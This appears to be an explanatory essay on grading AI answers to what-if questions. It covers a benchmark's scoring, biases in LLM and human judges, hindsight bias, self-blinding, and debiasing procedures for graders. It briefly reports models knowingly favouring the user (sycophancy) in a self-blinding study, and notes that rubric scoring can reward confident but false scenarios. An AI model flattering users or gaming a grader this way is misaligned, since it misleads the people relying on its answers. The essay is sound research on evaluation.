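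GPT-5.4 grades each answer in two ways. For the process score, it builds a causal graph by splitting the answer into claims and drawing an arrow wherever one claim seems to lead to another. It then accepts each arrow only if the answer clearly states both claims and the connection between them. The process score is the share of arrows it accepts. For the rubric score, it gives the answer 1 to 10 points on each criterion and divides the total by the maximum. The final score is the average of the two, on a scale from 0 to 100.

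One question is what would have happened if the United States had had female combat pilots in the Second World War. The researchers' example answer predicts a modest military benefit and a much larger effect on society, because women veterans with combat records would have made it harder to abolish women's military roles after the war. The judge should accept the arrow for this link between combat records and military roles, since it is stated outright. In the next sentence of the answer, campaigns for equal pay and for women's integration into the forces might have advanced earlier, but this is not attributed to the survival of the military roles, so a strict judge could reject an arrow between those two claims. If the judge accepted 14 of 20 arrows, the process score would be 70.

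The table shows the marks that the judge gave this answer on its rubric.

| Criterion | Mark out of 10 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A credible change that would have let women fly in combat | 3 | Names no such change |
| How the forces would have recruited, trained and assigned them | 5 | Gives no route into combat units |
| Effects on the war | 6 | Says little about how many women would have flown |
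| Effects on politics and society | 6 | Says little about a backlash after the war |
| Consistency and treatment of uncertainty | 5 | Omits comparisons such as Soviet women pilots |

The marks add up to 25 out of 50, a rubric score of 50. With a process score of 70, the final score would be 60. The answer gets its lowest mark for never explaining how the antecedent could have come about, a fault that a casual reader could easily miss. This matters because a policy forced on reluctant generals might have different effects from one that followed decades of change.

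Six models answered all 220 questions.

| Model | Process score | Rubric score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

All six models had lower process scores on history and society than on science and technology. GPT-5.5's fell from 72.77 to 57.38. Part of that gap seems to come from how the model writes its answers, because a prompt designed for counterfactual reasoning raised its process score on history and society to 68.32. In answers with a final score below 60, the most common fault in every model was a missing or unsupported causal link. Many of these answers also strayed from the antecedent, including 14.5 percent of GPT-5.5's and 30 to 39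 percent of the other models'.

Some easy tricks do little to raise scores under this method. An answer that only restated the question got a final score of about 6, almost all of it from the minimum mark of 1 on each criterion. Asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers changed its final score by less than 1 point.

### A coherent answer can be false

The researchers say their scores measure whether an answer is coherent, supports its claims in the text and covers what the rubric asks for, not whether the causes would really have had those effects. For the process score, the judge is instructed to reject a link that rests only on outside knowledge. That stops the judge from filling gaps in a vague answer, but a false link can also pass if the answer states it clearly.

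An answer about the Haifa daycare centres might read, "Without the fine, parents would have had less reason to hurry, so more would have come late, so teachers would have had to stay longer." This answer could get a perfect process score because both links are explicit, but the evidence from those centres is that fewer parents would have come late without the fine.

The rubric score gives some protection because the judge must cap the average mark at 6 if it finds a serious factual error. It could find this error only if it had information about the study or did not assume that the common belief about fines was true. A rubric writer who held that belief might even include a criterion such as "explains how removing the fine weakens the incentive to be punctual", and the false answer would earn extra marks. Similarly, someone who writes a rubric about Lehman knows the bank collapsed and may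 ask for the causes that look important in hindsight.

The limits on the average mark also penalize overconfidence less than omissions. An answer that is overconfident about speculative events can still average 8, while one that doesn't explain how its conclusions would come about can average at most 6, and one that misses a major part of the rubric at most 7. Suppose one answer confidently describes two years of Lehman's life after a loan, and another says that the bank would very probably have opened on Monday but that the evidence does not settle its later fate. If the rubric asks for long-term consequences, the judge might treat the second answer as incomplete and prefer the first. Every rubric is also meant to reward good treatment of uncertainty, which would help the second answer, but in the pilots example that was only part of one criterion in five. Scoring answers this way could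 encourage models to add detailed scenarios, which made alternative histories seem more likely to Tetlock and Lebow's experts.

### What agreement with people can show

The researchers checked the judge against human graders. Its final scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between two humans. When they repeated the evaluation with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the six models ranked in the same order, and their final scores changed by only 0.63 points on average.

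The second check was important because a GPT model had ranked another GPT model first. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,312 comparisons by judges from four families of open models in *Who Judges Matters*, and found that each family favoured its own answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Such favouritism can't explain GPT-5.5's lead here, because the Claude judge scored GPT-5.5 slightly higher than the GPT judge had, and Claude Opus 4.7 slightly lower.

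Neither check can detect a bias that all the graders have in common. Suppose each grader's score is the sum of three parts: the answer's accuracy, a bonus for fitting what everybody knows about the outcome, and random error. The bonus is the same for every grader and has nothing to do with accuracy. If s is the share of the graders' common variation that comes from accuracy, and two graders' scores have a correlation of 0.937, then the correlation between one grader's scores and accuracy is

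√(0.937 × s).

| Share of common variation due to accuracy (s) | Correlation between two graders | Correlation between a grader and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.94 | 0.43 |

The graders agree equally well in all three rows. In the second row, a judge that measured accuracy perfectly would correlate at only 0.68 with each human, so it would look worse than GPT-5.4, which achieved 0.83. A company that chose its model judges by their agreement with people would reject the perfect judge and keep one that shared the human bias. The figures in the table are invented apart from the 0.94, and nobody knows how large the shared bias is for WhatIfBench.

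People and models share some biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier research in which fake references and elaborate formatting influenced both human and model judges. It also describes how model judges tend to overlook faulty reasoning when the final result is correct. What-if questions usually have no result to check, but a judge could similarly overlook faulty reasoning when the conclusion fits its expectations.

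Using a stronger judge, or several judges, helps only somewhat. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the weakest model changed its verdict in 32 percent of cases when the two answers swapped places, and the strongest models still did so in 12 to 15 percent. Majority votes added little because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. To find a bias that people and model judges share, researchers would need questions with known answers, such as policies with measured effects or games they can replay. They could then test whether the model judge scores accurate answers higher than coherent but false ones.

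### Hindsight bias in language models

Researchers have also tested language models directly for hindsight bias. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, for 30 biases. For each bias, they used 1,000 pairs of nearly identical management decisions, in which only one version contained a feature that should trigger the bias.

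The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In its simplest form, it is the difference between a model's two answers divided by the larger one. A model that answered 40 percent in one version and 60 percent in the other would score 0.33, which was the average for hindsight bias. All 20 models had positive scores, from 0.12 for the smallest Llama model to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Newer models behaved differently in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, a November 2026 study with preregistered hypotheses. A model first estimates how likely an outcome is in an everyday situation. In a separate session, the same model is told that the outcome happened, but must ignore that and estimate its likelihood from the situation alone. If the model had the same bias as Fischhoff's students, the second estimate would be higher.

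The second estimate was lower on average for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's fell by 1.9 points at a low reasoning setting and by 4.0 points at a high one. The study does not identify the cause. The situations come from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them in training, and the wording of the backward-looking question may also have affected the estimates.

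The models may also have overcorrected. Claude's estimates were 3.9 points higher when the prompt asked the same backward-looking question without the instruction to set the outcome aside. Gemini's were only 0.9 points higher at the high setting, still about 3 points below its original estimates.

The study also tested whether asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them helps. With this method, Gemini's shift at the high setting went from −4.0 points to +0.5, close to no bias. But the method did not help consistently. In another condition, models had to estimate the probability of an outcome after being told it had happened, so the right answer was 100 percent. Asking for five estimates brought Claude 4.2 points closer to 100 percent but moved the open model gpt-oss-120b 10.7 points further away.

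The newer models therefore did not show the human pattern in this test, but this is not enough to conclude that language models no longer have hindsight bias. The two studies used different questions, so comparing their results doesn't measure progress from 2024 to 2026. The later study also cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models compared clinical timelines. Neither test involved grading answers about what would have happened under a different choice. A model judge that grades such answers usually gets no warning that the outcome could mislead it, and it may never estimate the probability separately.

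### Asking a copy that has not seen the information

A developer can withhold a fact from a judge instead of telling the judge to ignore it. In January 2026, Christian and Mazor tested this with GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. In their first experiment, the models made 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and the irrelevant information was the person's race and gender. They did not study outcomes.

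Christian and Mazor compared each decision with the one the same model made when the text did not mention race or gender, and measured the difference in log-odds. A shift of 3.85 in log-odds raises a 50 percent chance of answering "yes" to 98 percent.

| Instruction | Average distance from the blind answer, Qwen2.5-7B | Average distance from the blind answer, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
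| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a version without them, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the model's answers further from those it gave when it really did not know. The instructions reduced some differences between groups, and the last one removed any clear difference by race or gender. But a model can treat groups equally on average and still decide many individual cases differently than it would without knowing.

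*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores can pull a model judge's score towards them. In the case where the researchers tried remedies, neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect.

With self-blinding, a model doesn't have to pretend it hasn't seen the biasing information. It rewrites the question without that information and sends it to a fresh copy of itself, which hasn't seen the conversation and sends back an answer. When Christian and Mazor supplied the answer of a properly blinded copy, both models mostly followed it. Their decisions were closer to those made without the biasing information than when they were given no instruction, and no longer clearly favoured any group.

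The models were less reliable when they had to do the blinding themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy of itself in only 24 percent of cases, and Qwen did so in 30 percent. A third of GPT-4.1's requests and 78 percent of Qwen's still revealed the person's gender through pronouns. The original model can also overrule the copy. In a second experiment, about disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83 percent of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76 percent when it did not. Christian and Mazor take this as a sign that the models sometimes favour the user knowingly.

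They compare the failed instructions with hindsight bias in people, who cannot work out what they would have thought without a piece of information. There is no copy of a person who never learned it, so the nearest substitute is someone else who doesn't know it, like Fischhoff's uninformed students, but two people differ in many other ways. A model can be compared with a copy of itself that differs only in what the prompt contains.

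The method should suit what-if questions about private events. If a company describes a spring launch that failed and asks how an autumn launch would have gone, a copy that reads only about the product and the market can estimate the chance of failure without knowing that the spring launch failed. The developer would also have to remove any mention of the failure from the answers that the copy grades, since a what-if answer usually mentions what really happened.

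However, hiding the outcome removes evidence as well as bias. If a family asks whether the patient would have survived with tablets instead of surgery, the answer should take account of how the patient died. A copy of the model that isn't told about the death can judge whether surgery was a reasonable choice, but it has little evidence about what would have happened to this patient on tablets.

### Outcomes that the model already knows

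Self-blinding can't hide an outcome that the model learned in training, because the model's copy had the same training. Even if a developer deletes every mention of Lehman's bankruptcy from the prompt, the copy will still have information about it from training.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* shows how much such knowledge can matter. Nine models answered forecasting questions from Metaculus tournaments, with and without an instruction to use only what was known before 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training ended, and others happened afterwards. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the events they could have learned about. The instruction closed 48 percent of that gap on average. It closed 91 percent for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars receive so much coverage. Models trained to reason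 at length had larger remaining gaps than the others.

Later events might have been harder to predict, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to January 2025, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, had a worse score of 0.204. On events after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

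An outcome learned in training may be harder for a model to discount than one stated in the prompt, because it need not appear in the prompt at all. This may explain the apparent conflict between these results and the November study, in which the prompt stated the outcome to set aside and the models' answers moved away from it.

A developer can at least check whether a judge seems able to recall an outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a test in which a model is given only a company and a date, and must answer whether the company's investment went up or down, or that it doesn't know. The combined probability of "up" and "down" measures how confident the model is that it can recall the answer. For Amazon in the third quarter of 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 97 percent, and Amazon's investment had risen from 5.5 to 9.0 percent of its assets.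 A developer could similarly test a judge on whether Lehman survived 2008, and exclude the judge from that question if it could recall the answer. But a judge that can't recall an outcome when asked directly might still have absorbed it from related text.

For recent events, a developer could use a judge model whose training data ended before the outcome. For Lehman's bankruptcy, the data would have to end before September 15, 2008. It would then also lack the later investigations that uncovered much of the evidence about the bank's collateral. The developer could add that evidence to the prompt, but investigators collected it because the bank had failed, and their choice of what to examine could hint at the outcome.

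## Experiments that tried to correct biased judges

A developer can choose a model judge whose training data ended before an event, but people who know how it turned out can't unlearn it. Psychologists have therefore looked for ways to reduce the influence of that knowledge. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) build on Fischhoff's distinction between biases that come from the person and biases that come from the task. So one can try to improve judgments by changing how graders think or by changing what they see and have to do.

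### Thinking of other outcomes

Fischhoff advised people to try to convince themselves that things might have gone differently. He and Paul Slovic tested this in *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), in which people read descriptions of scientific studies. In one study, researchers treated a hurricane with a chemical that could have made it stronger or weaker. Participants who learned the result found it less surprising, and thought it more likely to recur if the study were repeated, than those who considered it only as a possibility. This difference shrank, but did not disappear, when people had to explain how the study could have come out the other way.

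Chen and colleagues later repeated the first of the original experiments with 608 people and again found the bias, with an average effect of d = 0.40. This means that the average person who knows a result is more biased towards it than about 66 percent of those who don't. The replication does not show whether the remedy would also replicate.

Hal Arkes and colleagues tried a similar remedy on neuropsychologists in 1988. Those who had been told a patient's diagnosis wrote down one reason why each possible diagnosis might have been correct, and fewer of them then showed hindsight bias.

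*Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) provides weaker support. It gave 112 online workers and 166 psychology students descriptions of four studies, with or without the results, and asked everyone to explain how each study could have turned out differently. Knowing the result made a significant difference in only 2 of 16 comparisons, and Munnich and colleagues suggest that explaining the alternative had removed the bias. But no group skipped this step, so there was nothing to compare it against. The participants who weren't told the results also had to explain why the actual result might occur. This could have made it seem more likely to them too, hiding a bias in those who knew it.

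The number of alternatives people are asked to list matters. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, gave students Fischhoff's account of the Gurkha war and told most of them that one side had won. Some then listed two ways the other side could have won, and others tried to list ten. The table shows the results of the second experiment, which had 79 students.

| What the students knew and did | Mean probability of the reported victory |
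|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48.3% |
| Knew who won, listed nothing | 58.2% |
| Knew who won, listed two alternatives | 54.3% |
| Knew who won, tried to list ten | 68.0% |

Asking students to list ten alternatives roughly doubled the bias, from 10 points to 20. They listed fewer than nine on average and gave the task a median difficulty rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 3 among students who listed two. Sanna and colleagues think the students asked for ten took the difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have ended differently.

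It is less clear that listing two alternatives helped. The estimate fell by 4 points, but each group had only about 20 students, so the data are compatible with anything from eliminating the bias to slightly increasing it. In the first experiment, students who listed two ways for the losing side to win still put its chances about 10 points lower than students who didn't know the outcome did. That gap was not statistically significant, but it is as large as the ordinary bias in the second experiment.

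A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, supports the explanation based on difficulty. Participants listed 4 or 12 ways that a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, whose estimates tended to move the other way. Graders often know little about the subject of a what-if question, so it would be honest and perhaps useful to remind them that their failure to think of alternatives is weak evidence that there were few.

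An AI answer can also supply the alternatives, so the grader avoids the difficulty of thinking of them. But detailed scenarios can push estimates too far in the other direction, as they did for the experts who unpacked the missile crisis.

### Telling people to resist hindsight

After an accident, courts have to judge precautions by what people could have known beforehand. In Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, 76 Stanford students listened to a half-hour recording about a drawbridge in Duluth, Minnesota. The city didn't need a bridge operator in winter, when the river usually froze. But ice or a loose boat could get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge.

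One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting and decided whether the city should hire an operator. The other two groups heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so for all three groups, hiring an operator was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent.

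At the planning meeting, 6 of 25 students (24 percent) wanted to hire an operator. At the trial, 15 of 26 (58 percent) held the city liable for not hiring one. In the third group, the judge warned that hindsight is "always 20/20" and asked the students to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. Of these 25 students, 14 (56 percent) still held the city liable.

The underlying estimates differed less than these verdicts suggest. Judging by the published averages, students put the yearly risk at about 9 percent before the flood and 13 percent after it. This 4-point difference had a large effect on the verdicts because the threshold lay between the two figures. Some students may instead have decided on liability first and then picked a percentage to match. Graders who can only mark an answer right or wrong also work with a threshold, so a small bias could reverse many of their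 marks.

The trial is weak evidence that the warning was useless. With about 25 students in each group, it could have failed to detect a drop of almost 30 percentage points in the share of liability verdicts. But Kamin and Rachlinski cite other studies with similar results. Warnings about hindsight bias had failed in three earlier experiments, and neither urging people to try harder nor rewarding them for unbiased answers had worked.

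Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that their students may not have done what the judge asked. In the successful experiments, people had to state reasons or list facts in support of other outcomes, whereas the students only had to think about them. A court could have jurors write out alternatives on the verdict form. A company could require its graders to enter one or two alternatives before they score an answer, instead of adding a warning to its guidelines. Asking separately for a foresight judgment might also help, since people who had just given a hindsight estimate lowered their estimate when researchers asked for a foresight judgment.

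### Keeping the outcome from the judge

Experiments on hindsight also test the effect of withholding the outcome, because they compare people who know it with people who don't. In the Dutch study of emergency care, for example, doctors judged the abdominal case much less harshly when they did not know that it had ended badly. The effect of hiding an outcome is therefore much better established than the effect of any instruction, but outcomes are difficult to hide outside a laboratory.

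Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal by the legal scholars Wexler and Schopp to split trials, so that jurors would learn what had happened only after deciding whether the defendant had been careless. Courts already split some trials into separate parts on liability and damages, and research suggests that this may lead juries to find defendants liable less often. But jurors would probably guess that there had been an accident, since otherwise nobody would have sued.

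A grader can infer the outcome from a what-if question in the same way. Suppose 10 percent of patients die after an operation. Half of the bereaved families ask an AI system whether tablets would have been better, but only one in 100 of the other families does. Even if the company deletes every mention of the result, a grader who knows these figures can infer an 85 percent chance that the patient died, just because the family asked. The company could make this guess less reliable by adding questions about operations that went well.

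Famous outcomes, such as the collapse of Lehman Brothers, are harder to hide. Changing the bank's name would not help if the question still described a large American investment bank that ran out of cash in September 2008. Removing enough detail to disguise the bank would also remove the evidence about its debts and collateral that a good answer depends on. Self-blinding has the same limit when a model learned the outcome in training. A company could look for graders who have never heard of Lehman, but they would probably also know less about banking.

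If the outcome can't be hidden, graders can write down an estimate before they read the AI answer. This keeps the answer from swaying their estimate, but it doesn't protect them from hindsight because they already know the outcome. There is also some reason to doubt that an earlier record changes how people feel about an outcome. Rubin reports that Blank and colleagues asked 351 scientists at conferences how expected their results had been. Their answers had almost no correlation (−0.01) with whether they had preregistered the research (published their questions and planned analyses before seeing the results). But the scientists had chosen whether to preregister, and a study plan is not the same as a stated probability. Even if a written estimate doesn't reduce the bias, it lets the company measure how far the grader's view moves afterwards.

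### Helping people check an AI system's answer

The remedies described so far address bias that comes from knowing an outcome. Graders of AI answers also know the AI system's conclusion, and they may defer to it. Recchia and colleagues tested two kinds of help for such graders.

In the first study, 192 people answered four two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they gave an answer and a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 about the problem for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time. Its answer was correct for exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants also read two arguments by the model before the conversation, one for each possible answer.

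| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All participants, before talking to the model | 55% |
| Participants without the two arguments, afterwards | 69% |
| Participants with the two arguments, afterwards | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The difference between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance. Across both groups, participants did worse than the model, so they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

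When the model was wrong, participants who had read the arguments were more accurate than those who had not, although this comparison was exploratory. The arguments also made people rely less on the model in general. From the average initial estimate of 53 percent for the model's answer, the typical change would bring someone who had read both arguments to about 77 percent, and someone who had not to about 85 percent. Relying less on the model reduces accuracy when the model is right, which may be why the group with arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall (an average Brier score of 0.376, against 0.329).

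Whether such help is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. In a hypothetical case, reading both arguments makes graders 20 percentage points more accurate when the model is wrong and 5 points less accurate when it is right. Their overall accuracy would rise slightly with a model that is right 75 percent of the time, but fall by almost 4 points with one that is right 95 percent of the time. The problem will grow as models improve, because there will be fewer errors to catch.

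People may also find it harder to catch a stronger model contradicting itself than to catch GPT-3.5, which is weak by current standards. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations after which a participant gave the right answer even though the model's original answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer by asking several questions, or both.

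The participants also started with little idea of the answers, unlike a grader who is certain that a fine makes parents more punctual. If an AI system gives that grader the accurate answer about the Haifa daycare centres and arguments for both sides, one argument will support the grader's mistaken belief. The study does not show whether the other argument would correct that belief.

In the second study, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, after researching them online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims, but this gave no overall advantage.

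### A procedure for grading one counterfactual answer

These experiments suggest a four-step procedure. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Tested or untested |
|---|---|
| Hide the outcome where possible | Tested on people who judge past events and decisions, but not on graders of what-if answers |
| Before reading the answer, record a probability and one or two reasons why it might be wrong | Giving reasons: tested, with mixed results. Recording a probability: untested as a remedy |
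| Score the evidence separately from the conclusion | Untested as a remedy |
| Include questions with known answers, some of them surprising | Untested as a check for these biases |

For example, a company whose spring launch failed might ask how likely an autumn launch would have been to fail. The grader first reads a description of the product and the market that leaves out the result of the spring launch. The grader puts the chance of failure in autumn at 55 percent, then writes down one reason it might be lower and one reason it might be higher. Asking for ten reasons could make the first estimate seem more certain than it is.

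The grader then reads the AI answer, from which the company has also removed the spring result. The answer gives a 40 percent chance of failure. Before judging that figure, the grader scores the evidence on whether the answer changes only the launch date, whether it uses similar launches for comparison, and whether it explains how the season would affect sales. If the grader gives the evidence a high score and the conclusion a low one, they have to explain what is wrong with the inference. "I expected a higher figure" would not be an acceptable reason.

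Scoring the reasoning separately does not guarantee that judges will ignore the outcome. Fischhoff's students found different facts relevant depending on the ending they had read, and the Dutch supervisors gave reasoning better marks when the patient's outcome was better. A stricter procedure would remove the final figure from the evidence before giving it to another grader.

After the grader submits these scores, the company can reveal that the spring launch failed and let the grader revise them. This matters when the outcome is evidence, as when a patient's cause of death affects whether tablets would have worked. The company should keep both sets of scores. A large change is justified if the failure revealed a defect that would have remained in autumn, but it looks like hindsight bias if the grader can't name anything the failure revealed.

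In the last step, the company mixes in questions whose answers researchers have measured, such as what would have happened in Haifa without the fine. Graders choose between an accurate answer and an intuitive but wrong one. Some questions should have unsurprising answers, because otherwise graders could do well by always choosing the answer that seemed stranger. If the panel chose the accurate answer 90 percent of the time when it was unsurprising but 45 percent of the time when it was surprising, the company would have good reason to suspect that its other preference data also favour intuitive answers.

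Twenty surprising questions are too few to assess one grader, because someone who got half of them right could have a true rate from about 30 to 70 percent. Results from the whole panel are more precise and also show the errors that graders share. The questions would need replacing from time to time, because a grader who has read about the daycare study can choose the right answer from memory and still rely on intuition for everything else.
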